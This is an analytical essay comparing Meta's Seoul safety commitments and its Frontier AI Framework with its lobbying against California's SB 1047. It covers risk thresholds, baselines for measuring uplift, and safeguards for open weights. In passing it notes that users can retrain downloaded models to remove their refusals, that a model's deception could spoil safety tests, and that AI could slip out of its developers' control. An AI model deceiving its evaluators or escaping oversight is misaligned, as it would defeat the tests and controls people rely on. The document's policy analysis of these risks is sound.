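# Meta's opposition to AI safety regulation and its own Frontier AI Framework: are they consistent?

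## What Meta promised in Seoul and why its lobbying raised a question

Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is also a large AI developer. In May 2024, at an intergovernmental summit in Seoul, it and fifteen other companies made a set of voluntary promises called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The most demanding promise was not to develop or deploy an AI model if the company could not keep its risks below a limit fixed in advance. Meta published its own limits in February 2025 in its Frontier AI Framework. Over the same period, it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made promises of this kind legally binding, and refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Whether the promise and the lobbying conflict depends on the wording of each and on what "conflict" means.

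### Frontier AI and open weights

The Seoul promises apply only to "frontier AI", which *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024) defines as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced ones. This threshold rises as the best models improve, so a model that trails them is not covered, even if it is far more capable than any that existed when the companies signed. Meta (2025) adopted this definition almost word for word in its own framework.

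Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it performs well, and anyone who has the weights has the model. In a closed release, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and people use the model through an app or a paid connection. The developer can then watch for misuse, block a user, add a filter or withdraw the model. In an open-weights release, anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own hardware and train it further. The industry usually calls this "open source", which *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) explains as making a technology's building blocks publicly available. Meta built its AI strategy on open-weights releases from 2023, with a family of models called Llama.

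Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot recall or patch their copies. Users can also retrain the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests, and their copies run without any filters that were on the developer's servers. The same model may therefore be tolerably safe as a closed product but too dangerous as a download, and the developer cannot undo an open release if the tests before it turn out to be wrong.

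The Seoul text allows this difference, because companies should consider the context in which they deploy a model and may define their limits partly by it. Meta did so. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Meta belongs, reports in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* that the company rates a model's risk for the particular release it is considering, whether closed, limited or open.

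### The eight commitments

The text contains eight numbered commitments under three headings, which the governments called outcomes. Five of the eight concern the management of risk.

1. Companies assess the risks of their frontier models across the life of the model, including before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training.
2. They set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and they monitor how close each model comes. They explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples. They also take input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate", which for Meta means the United States.
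3. They describe the mitigations that will keep risk within the thresholds, such as changes to a model's behaviour or tighter security around unreleased weights.
4. They set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. They develop and deploy it further only if they judge that the residual risk, the risk left after mitigation, would stay below the line. In the extreme they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".
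5. They keep investing in their ability to do all of this.

Suppose a company sets its risk threshold at a model that would let someone with little training produce a known biological weapon. It tests a new model and finds that the model gives that much help. The company then trains the model to refuse such questions, adds a filter and tests again. If the model no longer gives that much help, the company may release it. If determined testers can still get that help, the company must hold the model back, and if no safeguard would reduce the risk enough, it must stop developing the model. If the company plans to release the weights openly, testers in the second round have to assume that users will remove the safeguards, which makes it much harder to stay below the threshold.

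The fourth commitment matters most, and it leaves the decision to each company. Signatories go ahead "only if they assess" that the risk is low enough, and no one else has to agree. They also commit to setting thresholds whose breach should be possible to assess, but the text gives no figure for "severe" or "intolerable". The Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers share no standard numerical definition of severity, and that estimates of frontier AI risk are more qualitative than those in nuclear engineering, where engineers can often use past rates of component failure.

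The last three commitments, on accountability and openness, are worded more loosely. The companies promise internal governance with assigned roles, enough resources and continuous review. They also promise to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should still share the information they withhold on these grounds with trusted actors such as their home governments. Finally, they promise to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks and the company's adherence to its own framework, so a company could meet this commitment by stating that outsiders take no part.

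The commitments also allow signatories to change their approach as the science develops, provided that they say so publicly and give their reasons. Rewriting a threshold is therefore not in itself a breach, which matters for what Meta did later.

### Who signed, and what followed

Nine of the sixteen original signatories were American: Meta, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Inflection AI. The others were Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Zhipu.ai from China, Mistral AI from France and Cohere from Canada. All sixteen promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published the first such frameworks in late 2023, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had proposed the idea that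 year.

Meta published its framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit opened. The accompanying announcement, *Our Approach to Frontier AI*, presented the framework as fulfilling Meta's Seoul commitment. Not every signatory had published a policy. The March edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies that had, including Magic and Nvidia, which were not among the original sixteen signatories. It also listed IBM and Samsung as having similar documents. The other four signatories, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai, were in neither group. In December 2025 METR listed the same twelve companies.

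The text sets no penalty for a signatory that missed the deadline. It describes the commitments as voluntary and provides no inspector or complaints procedure. At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four leading developers had also agreed voluntarily to open their systems to testing before deployment. According to press reports cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access by late April 2024. When the magazine asked the responsible ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

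Some of those who welcomed the commitments expected legislation to follow. In the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany the voluntary ones. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, saw a foundation for "concrete domestic regulation". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, did not say that law should follow, or mention thresholds or the promise to withhold a dangerous model. He discussed Llama 3 and the safety tools Meta had released alongside it, called wide access to the technology essential, and hoped for "continued streamlining of international initiatives". Meta therefore never promised to support legislation, either in the commitments or in its statement about them, so any conflict between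 its later lobbying and the Seoul commitments would have to be less direct.

### Three ways to bind a company

The rules Meta opposed or accepted after Seoul differed in who wrote the standard and who could enforce it, so "regulation" is too broad a term for them.

With a voluntary promise, the company writes the rule and judges its own compliance, and its reputation may suffer if it breaks the promise. General laws against misleading consumers or investors might apply to a false public statement about safety, but the complaint would be about the statement rather than the release of a dangerous model.

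A legislature can instead require a company to write a safety policy and follow it, as California did with SB 53, which became law in September 2025. In the passage that METR quotes, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers the thresholds the developer uses for catastrophic risk. The law specifies what the framework must cover but lets the company set the thresholds. A company that departs from its published framework now breaks the law, but one with a vague or undemanding framework can comply easily. The EU's code reduces this weakness a little because it calls for signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

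Alternatively, the state can set the standard itself. Nuclear regulators in the United States use their own risk thresholds to determine which safety measures are adequate. A similar AI law would set a limit on acceptable risk, and an agency or court would decide whether a developer had exceeded it, regardless of the developer's own framework.

Actual bills mix these approaches. SB 1047, for instance, combined a duty for developers to follow their own safety protocols with a general duty of reasonable care. A company might accept one duty and oppose the other, so Meta's opposition to the bill alone does little to show whether its positions are consistent.

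### Two senses of "fit"

On the face of it, Meta's promise and its lobbying are logically consistent. Meta can commit not to release a model above a set limit and still believe that the state should not have the power to punish it for doing so. Similarly, a person may give a tenth of their income to charity and vote against a law that would compel everyone to do the same.

Meta's lobbying would contradict its Seoul promise only if its reasons for opposing a law denied something the promise assumes. By signing in Seoul, Meta accepted that frontier models might pose severe risks, that a developer can set thresholds in advance, and that it can tell well enough when a model has reached one. A company that told legislators such risks were imaginary, or that nobody could assess them, could hardly have made that promise in good faith. But a company could consistently make the promise and still object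 that a bill puts liability on the wrong party or gives an agency too much discretion.

The practical sense of "fit" concerns credibility. A company has to keep a promise to hold back a finished model when it is most tempted to break it, after it has spent the money and while its rivals are releasing their own models. Outsiders have grounds to rely on the promise if they would find out about a breach and the company would face consequences for it. External enforcement would meet both conditions, because it gives a regulator, court or other outsider the power to check the company's conduct and impose consequences. Lobbying against such enforcement can therefore make the promise less credible without contradicting its wording.

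How much Meta's lobbying weakens its promise depends on what else supports the promise, such as published test results and the fear of public embarrassment. Meta also points to open release itself as a safeguard, because it lets the wider community assess its models independently and lets the company learn from the results. That is a real advantage over a closed model that only its developer can inspect, but the community can assess the released weights only once they are public, when Meta can no longer withhold them. The quality of the law matters too, because the defeat of a bill that would have caught few dangerous releases took little away from the promise.

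### Timeline

- 21 May 2024: Meta and fifteen other companies agreed to the Seoul commitments.
- 29 September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which Meta had opposed.
- 3 February 2025: Meta published its Frontier AI Framework.
- 10–11 February 2025: Governments and companies met at the Paris summit, the deadline for the frameworks.
- 18 July 2025: Meta announced that it would not sign the EU's code of practice.
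- 29 September 2025: Newsom signed SB 53.
- 8 April 2026: Meta announced a replacement framework, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, and launched Muse Spark, a closed model according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026).
- 10 August 2026: Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in *The Future is for Everyone*, called balance of power the foundation of safety.
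- 29 September 2026: Meta signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety, as Open Magazine reported in *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

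## The Frontier AI Framework of February 2025

Meta designed the 2025 Framework to get from a list of possible disasters to a decision about a particular model. Many developers begin with a capability, such as skill at hacking, and set a limit on it. Meta began with the harm and worked backwards, because the same capability can serve good and bad ends, and because capabilities change with the technology while the outcomes worth preventing stay much the same. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reports that capability limits were more common for biological risk, since developers can measure a capability more easily than a risk. But the Forum considered outcome-based limits an effective proxy for risk too.

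### From a catastrophe to a release decision

Meta first names six catastrophic outcomes. In the three cybersecurity outcomes, an AI breaks into a well-defended company network from start to finish without human help, finds and exploits critical unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can patch them, or runs long, elaborate scams on a scale that does widespread economic damage. In the three weapons outcomes, people with low or moderate skill obtain known chemical or biological weapons of medium impact, or highly skilled people either obtain high-impact biological weapons equivalent to known agents or develop ones with new capabilities.

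The framework then sets out eight threat scenarios, each describing an attacker and what the attacker would use the model to do. Under the first weapons outcome, for example, a small group without much training reliably carries out complex laboratory procedures. Meta then lists the enabling capabilities, which are what a model would have to do well for the scenario to work. In this example, the model would have to reconstruct complete protocols for difficult experiments and interpret scientific data such as images. Meta published only examples of these capabilities and withheld the detailed steps because it was still working out how to balance openness and security.

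Developers start with a "reference class" of comparable models to estimate roughly what to expect from the new one. Testers then check whether an early version of the model has all the enabling capabilities for a scenario, and whether they are strong enough. Meta calls this an absence validation test. If something is missing, training continues and the testers keep monitoring. If nothing is missing, they test whether the model could actually enable the scenario. They may use red teaming, in which experts try to extract dangerous help, or an uplift study, in which one group attempts a task with the model and a control group attempts it without. Testers are supposed to give the model the extra software tools a real attacker might add. They usually repeat the tests near the end of training.

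Finally, staff assign a risk level and assess the residual risk. A leadership team then asks for more evidence or safeguards, or approves the release.

Meta's reasoning is weakest in the step from a scenario to a catastrophe. A scenario covers one essential part of a route to the catastrophe, and Meta reasons that if the model cannot uniquely enable that part, nobody can use the model to bring about the catastrophe. That follows only if every route includes the part Meta chose to test, which is a strong assumption with one or two published scenarios for each outcome.

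### Which risks count

A risk enters the 2025 Framework only if it satisfies four conditions, each of which keeps something out.

- Plausible: Meta must be able to trace a causal path to the outcome and simulate at least one scenario along it. A danger that nobody yet knows how to test is excluded.
- Catastrophic: the harm must be large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible. Meta handles lesser harms elsewhere in its AI governance programme.
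- Net new: nobody can currently bring about the outcome with existing tools at that scale, at that cost or with that level of skill. This excludes an existing harm that AI only makes somewhat more frequent.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the effects at once, or no feasible measure can prevent them. Gradual damage that a society could still repair is excluded.

The third condition could also allow Meta to remove risks from its list. Meta reserves the right to remove an outcome that no longer meets the conditions, and an outcome is no longer "net new" once another company's model has made it achievable. Meta does not say it would remove outcomes for this reason, but nothing in the text prevents it.

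The framework's most conspicuous omission is loss of control, the possibility that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop it. The outcomes Meta lists all involve people misusing a model. According to METR's December 2025 comparison, the frameworks of Google DeepMind, xAI and Naver covered misalignment or loss of control, and those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon tracked AI that automates AI research. Meta mentions automated research only as something that could strengthen a model's other capabilities, and deception by a model only as something that could spoil a test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a SaferAI study that scored twelve companies' frameworks, credits Meta for publishing its conditions for including a risk but finds no explanation of why the missing risks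 fail them.

### What each risk level requires

Meta sets out three levels in a table, which in substance reads as follows.

| Level | Test | Consequence | Access and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable at least one threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the proposed deployment context | Stop development | A small number of experts, with protection against theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable" |
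| High | The model gives significant uplift towards a scenario but does not enable any scenario in full | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate | A core research team, with protection against hacking and theft |
| Moderate | The model would not give significant uplift | Release | Depends on the type of release |

Under the Frontier AI Framework, Meta withholds models rated critical, and also those rated high until safeguards bring the risk down to moderate. The two levels differ in internal development, which can continue at high risk but must stop at critical. A common summary wrongly says that Meta promised to withhold only critical models. The mistake is easy to make because the introduction explains how Meta will handle a critical model, while the consequences of a high rating are left to the table.

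The framework's table limits access to a high-risk model to a core research team, which rules out running one inside WhatsApp. Taken alone, two other passages might allow that. Meta writes that it will not release a high-risk model "externally", and its glossary treats a model inside Meta's own products as a "closed deployment", not directly available to external partners.

The requirement to stop development is much harder to trigger than it appears from the table. A critical rating requires a risk that Meta cannot mitigate "in the proposed deployment context", and Meta proposes the context. It could replace a planned download with access for a handful of users on a locked server. Filters that blocked nearly every question about biology would also count as mitigation, even if they made the model useless to biologists. A company willing to narrow its plans will therefore rarely have to stop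 development. It would still have to give up the release it wanted, which is a real loss, and Meta usually wanted an open release.

### After a critical finding

If a model appears to uniquely enable a threat scenario, Meta pauses development and follows four steps.

1. It applies mitigations to bring the risk down to moderate, as far as it can.
2. It holds a threat-modelling exercise to find out whether anything else still stands between an attacker and the catastrophe.
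3. If there are further barriers, it adds them to the Framework as new threat scenarios, runs the tests again and assigns the appropriate level.
4. If there are none, it goes on looking for mitigations and does not develop the model further until it has found adequate ones.

The third step can move a model down a risk level without any change to the model. Suppose testers find that a model would let an untrained group do the laboratory work for a known weapon, and Meta pauses development. Meta's experts then conclude that the group would still be unable to obtain the pathogen, an obstacle nobody had written down. Meta adds a scenario about obtaining it and finds that the model doesn't help with this. The laboratory scenario is no longer enough on its own to cause the catastrophe, so Meta can lower the model's rating to high and resume development.

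The idea behind this is sensible, since an attacker needs every step and a company that has misjudged which step is decisive should correct its account. But Meta would be looking for an overlooked barrier after an expensive model had failed the test, when it would have a strong incentive to find one. The Seoul signatories promised to act on thresholds defined in advance, which give stronger protection than a threshold the company can change in response to a result.

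The damage is limited partly because the reclassified model is still at the high level, so Meta cannot release it until further mitigations work. The Seoul text also requires Meta to be open about changes to its approach and give reasons, so outsiders should be able to see that it has added a scenario, though they would not necessarily learn which model prompted it.

### "Uniquely enable" and the choice of baseline

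Meta defines a uniquely enabling model as an "essential controlling factor" in an outcome, meaning that the threat scenario would not occur without that particular model. This test is demanding because if two companies' models can each guide an attacker through the same scenario, and the attacker can obtain either, neither model is uniquely enabling.

Three days after Meta published the framework, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, asked in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025) whether a model still counts as unique if another model, or a small group of human experts, could do the same. Under Meta's definition, it probably does not if another model could. If human experts could, the answer depends largely on whether the attacker in the scenario could recruit them, and Meta leaves this open.

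The high level does not require uniqueness, which matters a good deal, because a model that merely duplicates a rival's dangerous abilities might still be caught there. Whether it is depends on how Meta measures uplift. In its simplest form, uplift is the difference

$$U = p_{\text{with}} - p_{\text{without}},$$

where $p_{\text{with}}$ is a group's chance of completing a task with the new model and $p_{\text{without}}$ is the chance of a similar group that lacks it. Meta prescribes no formula, but it does say what the second group may use: existing resources, such as textbooks, the internet and existing AI models.

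A hypothetical example shows why the last item matters. A group has a 2% chance of completing a dangerous task without AI, and three successive models raise this to 5%, 8% and 11%. If testers compare each model with the one before, they find an increase of three percentage points each time, which they may well consider insignificant. Compared with having no AI, however, the third model raises the group's chance by nine points, making it more than five times as likely to succeed.

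Researchers call this kind of comparison marginal risk, and its critics worry mostly that the baseline will drift. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and examines the risks of moving from the first to the second. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likens the result to the frog in slowly heating water, since total risk can rise undetected. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects most directly to Meta's approach, calling it a "slippery slope" to make open-weights releases depend on comparisons with a developer's earlier open releases.

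Other companies did use fixed baselines. In the passages that METR quotes, OpenAI compares a model's help to novices with the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind compares certain weapons risks with a world without generative AI. But Stelling and colleagues point out that those two companies and Anthropic also took competitors' releases into account elsewhere. Meta differed in building the comparison into the definition of its highest risk level.

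There is a fair case for measuring marginal risk. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* considers it a generally sensible measure, and it is usually easier to estimate than total risk. If an open model only repeats what people can already get easily elsewhere, withholding it protects nobody. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes this point in terms of minimal added risk. A company needs this comparison to decide whether one more release will make the world more dangerous. But the Seoul promise was to keep severe risks below an intolerable level, and a series of small additions can together exceed that level even if no single model is to blame.

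The comparison also depends on how each model is released. An equally capable rival model that refuses dangerous questions is a poor substitute for one that anyone can download and alter. An uplift study would detect this difference if the control group had to use the rival with its safeguards working, but not if Meta treated the two models as equivalent. Meta did not specify which existing models count or in what condition. In April 2026, Meta changed the test from whether a model uniquely enables a harm to whether it contributes substantially to one.

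### Numbers, costs and who decides

In two footnotes, Meta admits that it has not quantified its thresholds. It writes that the science of evaluation was not yet advanced enough to provide definitive measures of uplift, or a fixed set of scores showing when a model's enabling capabilities were sufficient. Instead, experts deliberate and senior decision-makers approve the final assessment of uplift. The software scenario comes closest to a numerical threshold, since it requires the AI to find flaws that would take expert human teams a month or more on average.

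This was normal for the industry. Stelling and colleagues score Meta at 0% for numerical risk thresholds in their detailed table, where the highest score for any company is 25%, although they praise Meta's thresholds as relatively well quantified in their summary of the company. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a later attempt to do better, describes a procedure that uses historical frequencies, case studies and expert review to estimate how often an attack would succeed without language models, then estimates how much the models add. Meta's excuse in February 2025 was therefore reasonable, but it explains the lack of a number better than the lack of an outside judge. An outside judge matters more when a threshold is vague, because the result then depends more on who applies it.

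Meta's own leaders apply the 2025 Framework. External experts take part "where relevant" or "where appropriate", and no outsider can block a release. Stelling and colleagues give Meta 75% for having a clear procedure for deciding whether to go ahead, but nothing for internal audit or for a board committee overseeing risk.

The framework openly allows for cost in one place, where Meta promises to protect a critical model from theft only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". Meta attaches no such qualification to a high-risk model, so the framework as written lets expense limit security only for the more dangerous model. The technical limit is unavoidable because no defence is perfect, but Meta chose to add the commercial one and doesn't indicate how much expense would be too much.

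For any model below critical risk, Meta weighs potential benefits as well as risks in deciding how to develop and release it, though it concedes that nobody can measure either precisely. This includes high-risk models, which the framework's table rules out releasing. The two passages are compatible if Meta weighs benefits only once mitigations have brought a model down to moderate risk, which is the more natural reading. On a looser reading, the expected value of a release could influence whether Meta judged the model's uplift "significant". The Seoul text has no exception for models that are dangerous but useful.

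### Safeguards that stay behind on the server

Meta lists a few example mitigations. Most of them depend on Meta keeping control of the model, which it gives up in an open release.

| Mitigation | Model on Meta's servers | Model whose weights people have downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, here further training to refuse dangerous requests | Users cannot undo it, though they may find wording that gets round it | Users can train the refusals away |
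| Misuse filtering | Meta can block a request or an answer | Users need not run the filter |
| Response protocols | Meta can investigate and suspend an account | There is no account to suspend |
| Sanctions screening and geogating, which exclude listed people or places | Meta can check each time someone connects | Meta can check the first download but not later copies |
| Staged release | Meta can halt or reverse it at any stage | Meta can delay the weights but cannot take them back |

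Staged release is the most useful safeguard for open weights, because limiting access at first gives software makers time to fix the flaws that a model finds. It helps much less against weapons, where defenders may have nothing comparable to patch. Safety fine-tuning is part of the released weights and may deter a casual user, but it cannot be relied on against the small, determined groups in Meta's own weapons scenarios. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites DeepSeek-R1, an open model from China, as an example of how better reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can still talk a model out of its refusals, and how later fine-tuning can further weaken its protections.

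If applied honestly, the Framework is strictest about open releases, the kind Meta favoured, because most of these safeguards should count for little when testers assess an open model. Meta promises to consider how others might enhance a model's capabilities, but its explicit promise to stress-test mitigations covers only models that it is not considering for external release, as Stelling and colleagues noticed. Meta also lists better ways of monitoring open models after release among its topics for future research, so it knew that its monitoring methods were incomplete.

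In announcing the framework, Meta said little about this difficulty and described open-sourcing AI as "not optional" and essential to American leadership. A company can hold that view and still withhold a dangerous model, but the people applying the thresholds worked for a company that had publicly committed to open release as a strategy.

### How outsiders judged it

The Center for AI Policy found it refreshing that Meta, after so much campaigning for open models, acknowledged that some could be too dangerous to release. It criticised the framework's exclusive focus on misuse, the ambiguity of "uniquely", and the requirement that a model possess all the enabling capabilities for a threat. It argued that a model that helped greatly with one important step could escape some of the mitigations. This argument is right about the critical rating but less convincing about the high rating, which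 covers a model that significantly improves performance on key tasks without enabling the whole scenario. The group also said that nothing in the United States obliged Meta to keep its word, and it called for binding independent evaluations.

Meta's framework did comparatively well when scored on its text alone. Stelling and colleagues applied 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and placed Meta fourth of twelve with 21%, behind Anthropic (34%), OpenAI (33%) and G42 (24%). The median was 18%. Meta had the highest score of any company for risk modelling, because it published concrete scenarios and the reasoning that led to them, and for describing in words the harms it would not tolerate. It also shared the top score of 50% with three other companies for a commitment to halt development. Its governance score was 15%, below the median of 20%.

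These scores assess a company's written commitments, so a clear threshold can earn credit even if it is set too high to catch anything. On AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman that covers more of what companies do, Meta scored 5% overall and Google DeepMind 20%, though Stelling and colleagues had placed Google DeepMind just below Meta. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scores are low across the field partly because the science is young. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the state of the science only partly explains the low scores.

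### Measured against the Seoul commitments

Meta met the deadline for publishing a framework, but how far the contents match the eight commitments is a separate matter.

| Commitment | What Meta put in the 2025 Framework | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks across a model's life | Tests during and near the end of training, adjusted to the planned release, though with no fixed schedule | Largely met |
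| II. Set thresholds, explain them and take outside input | Three levels, a rationale and eight scenarios; general references to engagement with governments and experts | Met in form; breaches are hard for outsiders to assess |
| III. Explain how mitigations will keep risk within the thresholds | Security rules for each level and a short list of examples, without saying which safeguards suffice | Partly met |
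| IV. Set out what happens at a threshold, up to stopping | Release ban, development pause and four-step procedure | Met, with room to redraw the line |
| V. Keep investing in risk management | Three areas for further research | Met as a statement of intent |
| VI. Assign roles, responsibilities and resources | Review teams and a leadership team, but no named post and no stated resources | Partly met |
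| VII. Be transparent about implementation | Intention to keep publishing model cards and research papers, with no firm promise to publish the results of these risk tests | Partly met |
| VIII. Explain outsiders' part in assessing risk and adherence | Experts join workshops and testing where relevant; nothing on who checks that Meta follows the Framework | Partly met |

The framework also defines the models it covers inconsistently. Its opening section follows the Seoul wording and includes models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, but its glossary mentions only models that exceed them. A model that only matched its best rivals would meet the first definition but not the second, and that is the kind of frontier model a company trying to catch up is most likely to build.

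## California's SB 1047 compared with what Meta had promised

In June 2024, weeks after signing the Seoul commitments, Meta sent a letter opposing SB 1047 to Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote the bill. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* described the five-page letter as Meta's first public attack on state-level AI regulation. The bill is the earliest test of whether Meta's lobbying was consistent with its promise, and in some ways the clearest, because the Seoul commitments already included much of what the bill would have required.

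### What the bill would have required

The California Legislature passed the final version of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) at the end of August. It applied to "covered models", those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing at market prices. A fine-tuned version counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that training the most advanced models of the time had taken about a tenth of the 10²⁶ operations, so the bill would probably have covered no model on the market at first.

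The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", of which it listed four kinds:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does what would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other harms of comparable gravity.

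Under SB 1047, the model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. This test is easier to meet than Meta's 2025 test for critical risk, which requires the model to uniquely enable a threat scenario. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, but other covered models did not count as sources. A developer therefore could not have excused a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's frontier model gave the same one. By contrast, Meta's 2025 Framework lets testers include existing AI models in the baseline.

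Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the tests, the safeguards and the conditions for a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it. A "full shutdown" meant halting training and every copy under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded.

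The bill required the developer to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm before releasing it or using it for anything except training and evaluation. The developer also had to keep records that would let others repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the bill prohibited both release and use, even by the company's own staff.

From 2026 an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. A senior executive would have signed an annual statement to the state's attorney general, who could have sued for civil penalties, damages or a court order to stop a violation. Civil penalties would have been capped at 10% of the cost of the computing used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or about $10 million and $30 million for a model just over the cost threshold. These penalties would have applied only where a violation had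 caused death, injury, theft or damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety.

Wiener had weakened the bill in August. Calvin lists the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The amendments removed a planned agency called the Frontier Model Division, the threat of perjury charges for false certifications, and civil penalties for violations that had neither caused harm nor imminently threatened it. They also replaced the requirement that developers give "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with a requirement to take "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases.

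### Which duties were new to Meta

The table sorts the bill's main duties by how much they would have added to Meta's promises. When Meta opposed the bill, it had made only the Seoul promises. It published its Framework in 2025, four months after the veto.

| Duty in SB 1047 | What Meta promised | What the bill added |
|---|---|---|
| **Already promised** | | |
| Write, publish and follow a safety protocol | Seoul: publish a framework and adhere to the commitments | Enough detail for outsiders to check |
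| Test before release | Seoul: assess risks before deployment | Records that let others repeat the tests |
| Secure the model | Seoul: robust security for unreleased weights | Little beyond legal force |
| Withhold a model whose risk is too high | Seoul: neither develop nor deploy it. 2025: no release at high or critical risk | A court could overrule the company's judgement |
| **Enforcement only** | | |
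| Annual independent audit | Seoul: explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | A compulsory outside check |
| Statements and documents for the attorney general | Seoul: share details with trusted actors "as appropriate" | A fixed duty to a named official |
| Penalties and court orders | Nothing | Consequences for a breach |
| **New** | | |
| Be able to shut down every copy the developer controls | 2025: pause development at critical risk | A working off switch, ready before training |
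| Prevent serious harm by a model acting on its own | Seoul: unspecified "severe risks". 2025: misuse by people only | A danger missing from Meta's list |
| Take responsibility for some altered copies | Seoul: consider foreseeable misuse. 2025: consider how others might enhance a model | Legal responsibility after release |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours and protect whistleblowers | Seoul: "work toward information sharing" | A deadline, and rights for employees |

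Meta's Seoul promise was stricter than the bill on development. Meta had said that in extreme cases it would not develop a model at all. The bill's outright prohibition covered only use and release, and for training it required reasonable care.

The 2025 Framework would probably not have met the bill's requirements for a protocol. Meta withheld the detailed steps of its threat scenarios and relied on expert deliberation to measure uplift, so an auditor would have struggled to say whether the company had complied. The Framework also named no senior person responsible for compliance. Meta could have filled these gaps without changing its basic method.

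The rule on altered copies was the most serious addition for a company that gave away its model weights. A developer had to take reasonable care that "derivatives" of its model did not enable a critical harm, and the protocol had to explain how its tests accounted for later changes, including the removal of safeguards. In *Setting the Record Straight*, written for Encode Justice, another sponsor, Gandhi explained that responsibility passed to anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a model, and that below that figure it was supposed to stay with the original developer.

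SB 1047's final wording was unclear about fine-tuned copies of a model. Read literally, its definition of a derivative includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million, which excludes the cheap retraining that removes a model's refusals. This looks like a drafting error, because the sponsors described the reverse, but a court would have had to settle the meaning.

The intended rule was demanding. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which supported the bill, doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of copies that others had retrained with up to nearly a third of the original computing power. It cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour begins to change after retraining on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (fragments of text). GPT-4's original training used 13 trillion tokens, according to a leaked and uncertain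 estimate. In August the bill's standard changed from assurance to reasonable care, which partly addressed the committee's concern because developers no longer had to guarantee safety.

### Meta's objections and the sponsors' replies

Rob Sherman, the deputy chief privacy officer who signed Meta's letter to Wiener, wrote that the company shared the goal of developing the most capable models safely. In early August, Kevin McKinley, Meta's state policy manager, told the Los Angeles Times editorial board that the company was "aligned" with Wiener's goals but worried about innovation and found the bill "really hard" to fix (*This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears*, 2024). Both statements came before the August amendments, which Meta declined to discuss. The public record does not show Meta supporting the bill afterwards. IAPP's *California awaits fate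 of legislature-approved AI safety bill* still listed Meta among the major detractors, and the AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta had launched, favoured a veto.

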